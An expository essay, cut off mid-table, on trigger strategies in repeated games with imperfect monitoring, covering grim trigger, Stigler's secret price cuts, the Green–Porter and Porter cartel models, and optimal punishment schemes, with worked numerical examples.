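# Trigger strategies and punishment under noisy monitoring

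## Repeated cooperation and the problem of imperfect detection

A trigger strategy is a rule for parties who deal with each other repeatedly. A party following it cooperates until a specified signal appears, then punishes for a set time or forever. Game theorists use such rules to explain how people keep agreements that no court will enforce and that each of them could profit by breaking. A cartel is the usual example, because price-fixing firms can hardly sue a member who undercuts the agreed price. Villagers who insure one another informally are in a similar position, as are suppliers and customers who rely on an unwritten understanding.

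The threat of punishment can sustain cooperation in a simple way when everyone can see what everyone else does, but often they can't. A firm whose sales have fallen has to guess whether a rival cheated or demand was just weak that week. If it punishes, it may start a price war with firms that didn't cheat, but if it does nothing, its rivals learn that they can cheat safely.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

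Most of the theory can be explained with the prisoner's dilemma. Two parties choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, which means breaking the arrangement for a short-run gain. The table gives the payoff to the party choosing the row.

| | Other party cooperates | Other party defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −ℓ |
| Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

The temptation g > 0 is the extra gain from defecting while the other party cooperates, and ℓ > 0 is the loss to a party that cooperates alone. If the parties meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, since 1 + g > 1 and 0 > −ℓ. So both defect and get 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated.

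Repetition changes this because a defection today can reduce the defector's payoff tomorrow. How much that loss matters today depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff of 1 is worth δ if it comes next period and δ² if it comes the period after. A low δ may reflect impatience or the chance that the relationship could end at any time. Experimenters create the second condition in the laboratory by using a random draw after each round to decide whether there is another. Cooperation also requires that the parties not know which round is last. If they do, both defect in that round because they have no future payoffs to lose. Defecting in the round before then has no effect on what follows, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

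A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. It is always an equilibrium for every party to defect in every period, because a party that cooperates with permanent defectors only hurts itself. The interesting question is whether cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

### Grim trigger when everyone sees everything

The harshest trigger strategy is grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever. Suppose the other party follows it. Cooperating in every period yields

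1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Defecting yields 1 + g now and 0 in every later period. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when 1/(1 − δ) is at least 1 + g, which rearranges to

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

The discount factor has to be at least one third when the temptation is 0.5, one half when it is 1, and 0.8 when it is 4. Waiting before defecting doesn't help, because the choice is the same in every period while cooperation lasts.

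One might doubt the threat, since the punisher gives up its own cooperative payoff as well. But once the other party has switched to defecting for ever, defecting is the best reply, and neither side gains by backing out alone. (Both would gain if they could agree to forget the whole thing. The argument assumes that they don't.)

James Friedman generalized this reasoning in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), which treats an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, as a "supergame", an endless sequence of ordinary games among the same players. The players keep to the agreed conduct until someone deviates, then play the equilibrium of the single game forever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, restate the result: any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the single game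 can be sustained this way, provided the players discount the future little enough. Cooperation can become possible abruptly as the discount factor δ rises. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma, defection in every period is the only equilibrium when δ is below one half, but at one half permanent cooperation is also an equilibrium.

Under these assumptions nobody ever carries out the punishment, because each party sees that it would gain nothing by defecting. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, counted this as a drawback for anyone who studies real industries, since a deterrent that is never used leaves no trace in the data. And because the punishment never happens, the parties are no worse off if it is set to last for ever than if it is set to last a week, so they may as well choose the harshest one available.

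People often defect even when cooperation can be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 subjects played prisoner's dilemmas and saw each other's choices without error. By their seventh repeated game, subjects opened with cooperation 49 per cent of the time where δ was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and 14 per cent of the time where it was not. A larger loss ℓ also lowered cooperation, although ℓ does not appear in the condition on δ. This is probably because the condition assumes that the other party is playing grim trigger, and a subject who isn't sure of that has to worry about cooperating alone.

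### Stigler's problem of secret price cuts

Seven years before Friedman's paper, which leaves out the difficulty of detecting secret price cuts, George Stigler examined it in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). He argued that firms that want to collude must police their agreement, because a member that secretly cuts its price earns more than one that conforms. To do so, they need information about each other's prices. A discount offered to many customers is likely to leak. If rivals have a 1 per cent chance of hearing about each discount, a firm that gives discounts to 100 customers runs a 63 per cent risk of discovery, and with 1,000 customers discovery is practically certain. Discounts given quietly to a few large buyers are more dangerous to the cartel, because rivals may never see those prices and have to infer them from the movement of customers.

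Carlton and Peltzman (2010) illustrate the inference with six sellers and 60 buyers in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*. All six sellers charge the agreed price, and each buyer picks a seller every week by rolling a die. Each seller averages 10 sales a week, but chance alone will leave it with fewer than 8 in about one week in five. A seller that started a price war after every such week would be punishing rivals who had kept to the agreed price.

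Now suppose one rival cheats by offering a secret discount that draws away a tenth of this seller's usual trade, so that average sales drop from 10 to 9. The chance of a week with fewer than 8 sales rises only from about 20 per cent to about 30 per cent, so one such week is weak evidence of cheating.

A bad signal is an observation that is more likely after defection than after compliance, here a week with fewer than 8 sales. The false-alarm rate, p, is the probability of a bad signal in a period when everyone complies. The detection rate, q, is its probability in a period when one party defects. The likelihood ratio, q/p, measures how strongly a bad signal indicates defection. In the example it is about 1.5, which is weak evidence. Perfect monitoring is the special case in which p is 0 and q is 1.

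A seller can do better than this by waiting. Carlton and Peltzman compare the seller to a gambler who suspects a loaded die. A few lost rounds mean little, but 400 losses in 1,000 rounds, when chance alone would produce about 300, would show that the die is loaded. Waiting lets a cheat keep its gains in the meantime, and the wait is longer when a firm's sales vary more in normal times.

Stigler used a rough cut-off. A firm suspects a rival when the firm has lost unusually many old customers and the rival has picked up an unusually large share of them, where "unusually" means one standard deviation above the average. He estimated that an honest rival would meet both conditions about 10 per cent of the time, but he did not ask what happens to a rival that is wrongly suspected. Carlton and Peltzman note that he also left the punishment unspecified, assuming only that competition breaks out once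 the firms discover a cheat. Friedman, by contrast, worked out the punishment but assumed that detection never fails.

### Who sees the signal, and how it goes wrong

Theorists classify these situations by what each party sees. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, teaching notes from MIT, distinguishes three cases. Under perfect monitoring, everyone sees every action. Under public monitoring, everyone sees the same signal, which may be misleading. An example is a market price that every firm can see and that depends on total output and demand. Private monitoring is the general case, in which each party may see something different. Wolitzky's example is Stigler's cartel, where each firm knows only its own sales.

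When the signal is public, all parties know at the same moment that the trigger has been met, and they switch to punishment together. When signals are private, a firm that has had a terrible week doesn't know whether the others had one too, so it can't be sure whether they are about to punish or expect to keep cooperating. If it starts punishing alone, its rivals may well take that for cheating.

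Real cases can be hard to classify, and Stigler's own is disputed. Awaya and Krishna (2014), in *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion*, agree with Wolitzky that Stigler's firms do not see their rivals' prices or sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) read him as describing private prices and public quantities. Stigler's text gives some support to both readings. His firms start from their own lost customers, but they also seem to know which rival gained them, and he lets them pool what they know.

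A bad signal can also arise in different ways, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

A party may take the wrong action by mistake. Stigler imagined a price-cutter who, when caught, blames a disobedient subordinate. Presumably this excuse is sometimes true, and a salesman gave the discount even though head office meant to comply. The punisher then has sound evidence of a real defection, but the firm did not intend it.

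An observer can also misread a correct action. Stigler remarked that buyers often invent price offers from one seller to test another, and a firm that believes such a story will think a loyal rival has cheated. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 8*, studies the simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma in which each party misreads the other's last action with a small probability ε. The false-alarm rate is then ε and the detection rate is 1 − ε.

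The remaining possibility is that nobody made a mistake and something outside the arrangement moved the signal. Customers may switch sellers at random, or demand may fall and lower the price. Better instruments reduce errors of observation but help little here, because a firm with perfect sales records knows how far its sales fell but still doesn't know why. Outside shocks of this kind are central to the classic models of cartels. When one sets off a punishment although everyone complied, it is a false punishment in the full sense.

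### Grim trigger with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate

Grim trigger does badly when monitoring is noisy. If a public signal has a false-alarm rate p of 5 per cent, and both parties comply until the first alarm, each period has a 1 in 20 chance of being the last cooperative one. Cooperation then lasts 1/p periods on average, or 20. It has about an even chance of ending within 14 periods, and a little more than a third of such arrangements outlast 20. But all of them eventually end, after which two parties who never broke the agreement defect against each other forever.

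Patience, which made cooperation possible under perfect monitoring, now makes the outcome worse. Let v be the average payoff per period, with later periods weighted by the discount factor. The parties get 1 in the current period, and with probability 1 − p they go on as before, so that

v = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p)v, which gives v = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

With p at 5 per cent, v is about 0.69 when δ is 0.9, about 0.51 when δ is 0.95 and about 0.17 when δ is 0.99. As Wolitzky points out, v approaches 0, the payoff from never cooperating, as δ approaches 1. This happens because patient parties care about the distant future, and by then grim trigger will have them punishing each other permanently.

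When monitoring is noisy, severe punishment does harm even if everyone complies, because a bad signal can trigger it by mistake. Severity also does not guarantee deterrence. A defector is punished with probability q and a compliant party with probability p, and only the difference between the two gives anyone a reason to comply. If a bad signal were equally likely whether or not a party defected, even permanent punishment would deter nobody.

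In an equilibrium where everyone complies, every punishment falls on someone who complied, and the parties can work this out. They know the strategies and know that defecting was not worthwhile, so when a bad signal arrives, they know it was bad luck. Yet if they ignored it, defecting would become worthwhile. How can punishment based on such poor evidence deter anyone, and who bears the losses it causes?

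## How a price war can punish firms that never cheated

In the cartel that Green and Porter describe, all the members share the losses from a price war. The firms sell an identical product, and each chooses how much to produce. They all sell at one market price, which depends on their total output and on demand, and demand varies randomly from one period to the next. Each firm knows the price and its own output, but not demand or its rivals' output, so it can't tell whether a low price comes from weak demand or from a rival's overproduction.

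Suppose two firms have no production costs, and the price in an average week is 120 minus their total output. If they acted as one monopolist, each would produce 30, sell at 60 and earn 1,800 a week. But if one firm produces 30, the other does best by producing 45, which raises its own profit to 2,025 and cuts its rival's to 1,350. Each firm is doing the best it can against the other only when both produce 40. The price is then 40, and each earns 1,600. Economists call this the Cournot output, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed such markets in 1838. It corresponds to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The cartel exists to protect the extra 200 a week that each firm earns by holding output at 30.

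### The trigger price and the length of the war

The firms agree on a restricted output for each member and on a trigger price. They start in what Green and Porter call a normal period, in which every firm produces its restricted output. If the price stays at or above the trigger, the next period is normal too. If the price falls below it, the next T − 1 periods are reversionary, meaning that every firm produces its Cournot output regardless of the price. The firms then return to their restricted outputs until the price falls below the trigger again. If a period is a week and T is 11, the price war lasts ten weeks.

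The trigger has to be some way below the average price. Glenn Ellison, teaching the model at MIT in 2022, said that firms would be fighting all the time if they started a price war whenever the price missed its target. But a lower trigger makes it easier for a firm to produce a little too much without starting a war. Cheating only makes a war more likely, so the firms have to choose a trigger and a length of war that make the added risk costly enough to deter it.

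### What a firm gains and risks by producing more

Let π(r) be a firm's expected profit in a normal period if it produces r while the others keep to the agreement, and let c be its profit in a Cournot period. Let p(r) be the chance that the price falls below the trigger. At the agreed output, which we can call y, p(y) is simply the false-alarm rate p. The value to the firm of producing r in every normal period is then

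V(r) = π(r) + δ(1 − p(r))V(r) + p(r)[(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ⁻¹)c + δᵀV(r)].

The firm earns this period's profit. If the price holds up, it is in the same position next period. If not, it earns c for T − 1 periods and only then gets back to where it was. Solving for V(r) gives

V(r) = c/(1 − δ) + (π(r) − c)/(1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)p(r)).

The first term is what the firm would earn if there were no cartel and every firm produced Cournot output forever. The second is the value of belonging to the cartel, which grows with the profit premium π(r) − c and shrinks as price wars become more likely or longer.

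For the agreement to be an equilibrium, no firm may prefer another output to y. Small changes in output must therefore bring no gain, which gives the first-order condition

π′(y) = p′(y) × (δ − δᵀ)(V(y) − c/(1 − δ)).

The left side is the extra profit this period from producing slightly more. On the right, p′(y) is how much the extra output raises the chance of a war, and the rest is what a war costs the firm. So the firm weighs a sure gain now against an added risk of losing the premium for a while. The condition has to hold for every firm, and larger departures from y must also be unprofitable.

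Green and Porter give an example in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks and T is 11, figures close to those Porter had estimated for an American railroad cartel of the 1880s. A normal spell lasts 40 weeks on average and a war lasts ten, so the firms spend a fifth of their time at war.

If those figures apply to the two firms above, and the firms discount profits by a factor of 0.998 a week (a rate of about 10 per cent a year), a war costs each firm about 1,600, or eight weeks' premium. The loss is less than ten weeks' premium because another war might have started during those weeks anyway. At an output of 30, a firm's profit rises at a rate of 30 per extra unit, so an extra unit must add about 1.9 percentage points to the chance of a war to offset the gain. If random demand follows a bell curve and moves the price with a standard deviation of 4.7 per cent,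 a trigger price of about 54.50 achieves this and gives the 2.5 per cent false-alarm rate. A firm that raised its output to 45 units would gain 225 but almost certainly start a war.

Such poor evidence can deter cheating partly because a small rise in the chance of a low price is enough if a low price would cost the cheating firm a lot.

### The industries that fit

Green and Porter list four features that an industry must have for the model to apply.

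1. The industry is stable over time, so that firms can form accurate expectations about how it works.
2. Firms can change only their output. They cannot make their products different or divide the market by region. A firm that suspected a particular rival would therefore have no way of punishing it alone.
3. Apart from each firm's own production, all information is public. Firms know one another's costs, and they all see the same price, so they agree on whether a war is on.
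4. The information they use to monitor one another is imperfect. If it were perfect and compliance paid, no war would ever start.

Many real cartels don't meet these conditions. Firms that have split a country into territories will quickly notice if one of them sells in another's territory. Firms that take turns to win contracts will notice a low bid made out of turn. The sellers of high-voltage switchgear who used the phases of the moon to decide whose turn it was presumably would have noticed one. Under either arrangement, the threat of retaliation can deter cheating without anyone carrying it out. Green and Porter concede that their assumptions are restrictive and that the model's direct applicability is severely limited.

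Firms could instead monitor their market shares, or a price corrected for known changes in demand, because the argument requires only a common signal with some error in it.

### Why punish a firm that everyone knows is innocent?

Two conclusions follow, and both sound odd for a theory of punishment. No firm ever defects from the cartel. And the firms go to war although they know that weak demand, not cheating, brought the price down. The argument for the first goes like this:

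1. Every firm knows the agreement and its rivals' costs, so it can work out which output is most profitable for each rival.
2. The firms have chosen the trigger price and the length of the war so that the agreed output is the most profitable one in normal periods.
3. Every firm therefore knows that its rivals produced the agreed output.
4. Only total output and demand affect the price.
5. So when the price is low, every firm can conclude that demand was weak.

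As under grim trigger, each firm joins the price war because Cournot output is its best reply while the others produce Cournot output. Cutting its own output wouldn't end the war sooner, because the war lasts for a fixed time regardless of the price.

Green and Porter argue that a cartel must respond to low prices even when all its members have complied and know it, though the resulting price war seems wasteful. If firms ignored low prices, the first-order condition would no longer hold, because producing more would not raise the risk of a price war. Firms would then produce more, and compliance would end.

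I think the reply is right about the rule because of how the firms know their rivals are innocent, which doesn't involve inspecting anyone's factory.

 

The firms infer that their rivals did not cheat because cheating would have been unprofitable, and it would have been unprofitable because a low price starts a price war. If they did not start the war, they would lose their grounds for believing that their rivals complied. They also cannot make a one-time exception because weak demand was obviously to blame. By the same reasoning, weak demand is to blame every time, so the exception would cover every case.

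Firms can, however, accept an excuse based on independent evidence. If they can all read in the newspaper that their largest customers are on strike, they can allow for the strike when they set the trigger, and they lose nothing by doing so because cheating can't cause a strike. A price war then has to follow only low prices that public information doesn't explain.

In a simpler version of the model, which Ellison takes from a textbook by Jean Tirole, two suppliers set prices for one large customer. The customer orders from the cheaper supplier, or splits the order if their prices are equal, but in some months it orders nothing. A supplier with no sales in a month can't tell whether the customer stayed away or the rival offered a secret discount. Suppose both suppliers always charge the monopoly price, however many months they go without sales. Either could then undercut the other slightly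 and take every order without being punished. So charging the monopoly price unconditionally is not an equilibrium, however patient the suppliers are.

Suppose instead that a month without sales sets off T months of pricing at cost. If a is the chance that the customer orders nothing, compliance pays when

2(1 − a)δ + (2a − 1)δᵀ⁺¹ ≥ 1.

With δ at 0.95, a two-month price war is long enough to deter cheating when the customer stays away 10 per cent of the time. The war must last three months at 30 per cent and six at 40 per cent. Beyond about 47 per cent, even a permanent war would not deter cheating. In equilibrium, every price war follows a month in which the customer didn't buy from either supplier, and both suppliers can work this out.

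The reply does not settle whether the firms would go through with a price war when all of them would gain by calling it off together. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that parties who can talk would carry out punishments that hurt everyone, and the credibility of such threats remains an open question.

In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars are part of how a successful cartel works, provided the firms do carry them out. Economists had usually taken a sudden collapse in prices, followed by a sudden recovery, as a sign that a cartel had broken down and then re-formed, or that its members were fighting off a new entrant. Some had concluded that the authorities needn't intervene, because they thought competition was already defeating the cartel.

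### What the firms must already expect of each other

The reply also assumes that the firms share a detailed understanding. Each must know the trigger price, how long the war will last and how much it is expected to produce, and must be confident that the others know these things too. Farrell (2023), in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, points out that game theorists assume this understanding when they look for an equilibrium. They ask whether anyone would want to depart from strategies that everybody already expects, and say much less about how those expectations arose.

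Punishments are rational because of what firms expect each other to do. A shop whose neighbour is undercutting it has a reason to cut its price whatever the neighbour believes, but a firm has a reason to join a price war over last month's price only if it expects the others to join. Farrell calls such responses "bootstrapped" because if the other firms ignored last month's price, each firm would be right to ignore it too.

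A small misunderstanding can start a price war. In Farrell's example, one firm will start a war if any price is below $100, and another if any price is below $101. The first charges $100 in good faith, the second takes this for cheating, and the war starts after one period. Even firms that all watch one market price have to agree on which price is too low.

Green and Porter allowed that such an agreement could arise spontaneously, but thought it more natural, given how complicated it is, to assume that the firms had made it explicitly. Nearly thirty years later, in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) distinguished between starting a collusive arrangement and running one, and said that the theorems on repeated games deal only with running it. Two petrol stations that can see each other's prices might start colluding without communicating, but even in that trade,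 Canadian investigators found that retailers had been telephoning one another to agree on prices.

The firms can know that every punished firm is innocent only if they also have no doubts about each other's rationality or costs. If a firm thought that a rival might be reckless or might be hiding its costs, a low price would be some evidence that the rival had overproduced. The conclusion is therefore exact only within the model, and the members of a real cartel would probably have suspicions.

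### Porter's best trigger price

So far, the firms have agreed to produce the monopoly output. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, found that if firms also choose the trigger price and the length of the war that are best for them, they should generally agree to produce more than a monopolist would and accept a lower profit in normal periods.

If the two firms in the example agree on 32 units each instead of 30, each loses only 8 of its 1,800 in weekly profit, because profit changes very little near its peak. But a firm's marginal gain from extra output falls from 30 to 24. Because cheating is less tempting, the firms can lower the trigger price from about 54.50 to 50.50 and keep the war at ten weeks. False alarms then occur in about 1.7 per cent of normal weeks, so wars start after 57 normal weeks on average instead of 40. Allowing for the wars, each firm's average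 premium over Cournot profit rises from about 160 a week to about 164.

Porter also showed that the best total output never falls, and may rise, as demand becomes noisier. Suppose random demand moves the price twice as much as before, and the firms lower the trigger to keep the false-alarm rate at 2.5 per cent. If each firm produces 30 units, an extra unit now adds less than one percentage point to the chance of a war. A firm that produces it gains 30 and loses only about 13 from the added risk, so it will cheat. If they keep to ten-week wars, the firms have to raise the agreed output to about 37 each, which is most of the way to the Cournot level of 40 and halves the premium. They could do somewhat better by also adjusting the trigger and the length of the war.

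Having more firms also makes collusion less effective. As the number of firms grows, the cartel's best total output rises towards the Cournot level, and in the limit its premium disappears. This is more believable than the result under perfect monitoring. In Ellison's version of that case, N identical firms set prices and can sustain the monopoly price whenever the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/N. A hundred firms would need a δ of only 0.99, which he considers reasonable for a delay of a month, but nobody expects a hundred firms to collude. Ellison thinks the difficulty of knowing when a rival has cheated is probably the most important reason collusion is hard.

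Ellison and Porter seem to disagree about the best length for a price war. Ellison recommends the shortest war that deters cheating, since every extra month costs the firms money. Porter often found it best to make the war permanent, according to a survey by David Pearce quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010). The difference comes from what the firms can choose. Ellison's suppliers can't control how often their customer stays away, so they can save money only by shortening the war. Porter's firms can make the war permanent but set the trigger price so low that a war rarely starts. In the two-firm example, with output back at 30 each, a trigger of about 50.40 would start a permanent war after about 60 years on average, and the firms would keep 86 per cent of their premium, compared with 80 per cent under ten-week wars.

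A cartel also doesn't have to use a single trigger price or a price war of fixed length. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, dropped both restrictions and found that a best scheme among those that treat all firms alike still needs only two levels of output.

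## What deters, and what false punishment costs

The loss from false punishment is easier to calculate in the prisoner's dilemma than in a cartel, because each party has only two actions and both see the same signal, which is either good or bad. The signal's false-alarm rate is again p and its detection rate q.

Let L be what a punishment costs each party, measured in periods of cooperation. If L is 2, the punishment hurts as much as losing the payoff from two cooperative periods. A party that complies has a chance p of losing L, and a party that defects has a chance q. Defecting therefore raises a party's expected loss by (q − p)L, and it brings an immediate gain of g. Complying pays if

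(q − p)L ≥ g.

So deterrence depends on the gap between the two probabilities, not on how often the parties punish. Suppose the temptation is 0.5, and the signal is bad in 40 per cent of periods when both comply and in 50 per cent when one defects. The parties would often have cause to punish each other, but defecting would raise the risk of punishment by only ten percentage points, so each punishment would have to take away at least five periods' worth of cooperation. If the false-alarm rate were 5 per cent instead, compliant parties would see an eighth as many bad signals, and a punishment that took away about 1.1 periods' worth would be enough.

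### The incentive condition

How large L can be depends on what the parties have to lose. Suppose that after a bad signal both defect for T periods, ignoring any signals that arrive in the meantime, and then return to cooperation. (T here counts the periods of punishment themselves, whereas Green and Porter's wars last T − 1 periods.) Let v be the average payoff per period, measured from the start of a cooperative period. Then

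v = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p)v + δp·δᵀv.

This is Green and Porter's calculation with a payoff of 1 in normal periods and 0 during punishment. Solving for v gives

v = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δp(1 − δᵀ)).

A party that defects once and then goes back to the agreement gets 1 + g instead of 1, but faces the punishment with probability q instead of p. Complying is at least as good if

δ(1 − δᵀ)(q − p)v ≥ g(1 − δ).

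This is the earlier condition with L equal to δ(1 − δᵀ)v/(1 − δ). It is enough to check a single defection, because a party that can't gain by defecting once can't gain by a longer series of defections either. Substituting for v gives the condition in terms of the basic quantities:

δ(1 − δᵀ)(q − (1 + g)p) ≥ g(1 − δ).

The right side is positive, so the left side has to be positive too. That requires

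q/p > 1 + g.

No amount of patience or length of punishment can remove this requirement, because the punishment is a temporary loss of cooperation, and false punishments make cooperation less valuable. The smallest L that deters is g/(q − p). False alarms then reduce each party's payoff by an average of pL per period, while cooperation brings in 1. If pL were as high as 1, the parties would have nothing left to lose, so pg/(q − p) must be below 1, which is the same requirement.

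The threshold is hard to meet when evidence is weak. With the ratio of 1.5 in Carlton and Peltzman's example, punishment could deter only temptations below 0.5, even if every seller could see the weekly sales figure.

Patience still matters once the ratio is high enough. With permanent punishment, the condition becomes

δ ≥ g/(g + q − (1 + g)p),

which reduces to the condition for grim trigger under perfect monitoring when p is 0 and q is 1. With a temptation of 0.5, the lowest workable discount factor rises from one third to 0.54 if the parties detect only half of all defections and have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

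### The best payoff the parties can get

In a cooperative period each party earns 1 and has a chance p of losing L, so the average payoff is v = 1 − pL. The parties should therefore make the punishment just large enough to deter, with L = g/(q − p). Their payoff is then

v = 1 − g/(q/p − 1).

The discount factor drops out of the formula because two effects cancel exactly. More patient parties can deter defection with a smaller chance of punishment, but they also lose more from a given punishment. Wolitzky derives the formula for a partnership game with slightly different payoffs and shows that it gives the highest payoff in any equilibrium where both parties always take the same action as each other. Such an equilibrium can deter defection only by destroying some of the value of cooperation for both.

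The table applies the formula to a temptation of 0.5 and a detection rate of 0.5.

| False-alarm rate p | Likelihood ratio q/p | Smallest L that deters | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.944 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.667 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 5 | cooperation fails |

All of the shortfall from 1 is false punishment, since nobody defects. It grows quickly with the false-alarm rate because compliant parties suffer more punishments, and each punishment has to be harsher as the gap between p and q shrinks. At p = 0.4, deterrence requires an L of 5, but the expected loss pL can't exceed 1, which limits L to 2.5. Parties in that position need better evidence, which they might get by testing many periods' actions together before punishing. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method.

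The gap q − p determines how harsh the punishment must be, but the expected loss from false punishment also depends on p. A signal with p = 0.45 and q = 0.9 has the same gap as one with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, so the same L of 1.1 deters defection under both. The first signal catches 90 per cent of defections instead of 50 per cent, but it triggers false punishment nine times as often, which lowers the parties' best payoff from 0.944 to 0.5.

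The important quantity is (q − p)/p, which economists call the likelihood ratio difference. Sugaya and Wolitzky explain in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (2023) that it measures how strong an incentive one can create by attaching a reward or punishment to a particular signal. It also appears in the theory of incentive pay, where an employer sees an employee's results but not their effort.

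### Punishing with a chosen probability

Parties that punish for whole periods may be unable to choose the ideal L. In the first row of the table, where the discount factor is 0.95, punishing for one period adds only 0.41 to a defector's expected loss, less than the temptation of 0.5. Punishing for two adds 0.76, which is more than enough. The ideal punishment would last about a period and a quarter. If the parties always punish for two periods, they cooperate, but their average payoff is 0.915 instead of 0.944.

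They can recover the difference with a lottery. After a bad signal, they use a public random number to punish for two periods with probability 0.635, and otherwise carry on as if the signal had been good. The lottery reduces the expected punishment, which would be too large if it could only be adjusted by whole periods. It gives no information about what either party did. The number has to be public because both parties must switch to punishment together.

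Wolitzky's version, which he calls "tolerant grim trigger", uses a lottery to decide whether to punish permanently after a bad signal. In this example, each bad signal would have about a 6 per cent chance of ending cooperation permanently and would otherwise be ignored. Cooperation would last 323 periods on average and the payoff would again be 0.944, compared with 0.51 under ordinary grim trigger.

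Grim trigger also yields 0.944 at a discount factor of 0.54, the lowest at which these parties can cooperate, because permanent punishment is then just harsh enough to deter cheating. As the parties become more patient, permanent punishment becomes harsher than necessary, and they need to soften it to keep their payoff from falling.

A cartel that monitors a price usually doesn't need a lottery, because prices can take many closely spaced values and the firms can lower the trigger slightly instead.

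### Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's method

So far the parties have reacted to a bad signal in one fixed way. They might do better with a more elaborate scheme, such as a mild punishment after a slightly low price and a harsh one after a very low price, or a warning before the first punishment. There are infinitely many such schemes, too many to compare one by one. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti found a way to compare what the schemes are worth to the parties without listing the schemes. They applied it to symmetric cartels in 1986 and more generally in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990).

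After each signal, the agreement specifies what everyone will do from then on, and the value of that plan to a party is the party's continuation value. A party choosing its action today cares about later periods only through these values, so one can analyse today's choice as a single game in which each signal brings a bonus. *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) compares this to an employer motivating an employee with promised rewards. But no court will enforce the promises here, so each promised value has to be what the parties would get in some equilibrium of the remaining game.

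That sounds circular, since finding the equilibrium values requires already knowing them. Abreu and colleagues solved this by testing a whole set of values at once. They called a set self-generating if the parties can achieve every value in it by taking some action today, with no gain from deviating, and promising only values from the same set for tomorrow. Every value in a self-generating set is an equilibrium value, because the parties can keep each promise by making further promises of the same kind.

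The set containing just 0 and 0.944 passes in the example above, if the parties have a public lottery:

1. To achieve 0, both defect today and promise 0 tomorrow whatever the signal. Neither can gain by cooperating alone.
2. To achieve 0.944, both comply today. They promise 0.944 after a good signal. After a bad signal they hold a lottery with a 6.2 per cent chance of 0 and otherwise 0.944, which is worth 0.886 on average.

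A party that complies gets 0.05 from today's payoff and 0.894 from the promises, for a total of 0.944. A party that defects gets 0.075 today, but the higher chance of a bad signal reduces the value of the promises to 0.869, so its total is also 0.944 and it gains nothing by defecting.

The parties use only two continuation values, the best and the worst, which Abreu and colleagues showed is generally enough. Consider a symmetric cartel. The firms can't promise themselves more than the best equilibrium value, so they can create incentives only by threatening lower values. Suppose they impose a moderate punishment after any price within some low range. They could instead impose the worst punishment after the lowest prices in that range and none after the others. They can set the cutoff so that a compliant firm expects the same loss as before. A firm that overproduces would then expect a larger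 loss than before, because overproduction increases the likelihood of the lowest prices by a greater factor. This is more deterrence than the firms need, so they can punish a smaller range of prices and raise their profits.

David Pearce summarized the advice in a 1992 survey quoted in *Bang-bang rewards* (2010). Parties should punish as hard as they can, but "in as small and informative a region of signal space as possible." He added that they can't follow this literally when there are only a few possible signals, because they can't split a signal. With a public lottery, they can punish only some of the times a signal occurs, which has the same effect as splitting it.

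A third signal shows why the punishment region should be small. Suppose that besides the bad signal, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, there is a doubtful one that occurs in 10 per cent of periods when both comply and 20 per cent when one defects. It is real evidence of defection and, with a temptation of 0.5, could even sustain cooperation alone, at a payoff of 0.5. But if the parties punish after either signal, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.15 and the combined detection rate is 0.7, and their best payoff when they treat the two signals equally falls from 0.944 to 0.864. For the same deterrence, punishing after the doubtful signal reduces their payoff nine times as much as punishing after the bad one. They should use the doubtful signal only when the discount factor is between about 0.51 and 0.54, where even permanent punishment after the bad signal alone wouldn't deter defection.

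The cartel in Abreu and colleagues' model needs two levels of output and two ranges of prices. The firms keep to the lower output while the price stays in the first range. When it leaves that range, they switch to the higher output and stay there while the price is in the second range. The price therefore determines both when a price war starts and when it ends, whereas Green and Porter's wars last a fixed time. The war can also be harsher than ordinary Cournot competition, because each firm will accept very low profits for a while if that leads back to collusion. During such a war, a firm is tempted to produce too little, so a high price becomes the sign of possible cheating.

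### Severe and rare or mild and frequent

When there is only one bad signal, the parties have no reason to prefer harsh punishments to mild ones. Punishing permanently after 6 per cent of bad signals and punishing for two periods after 63.5 per cent of them both yield 0.944. Harsh punishments become preferable when signals differ in strength. Pearce pointed out that a milder punishment has to follow a wider range of signals, and a wider range usually separates defection from compliance less well.

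Suppose the parties see a reading that follows a bell curve, and one party's defection lowers the average reading by one standard deviation. The temptation is again 0.5. The table compares three triggers, each set at a different distance below the average reading under compliance.

| Trigger, in standard deviations below average | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | L needed | Lowest δ | Best average payoff |
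|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 3.7 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
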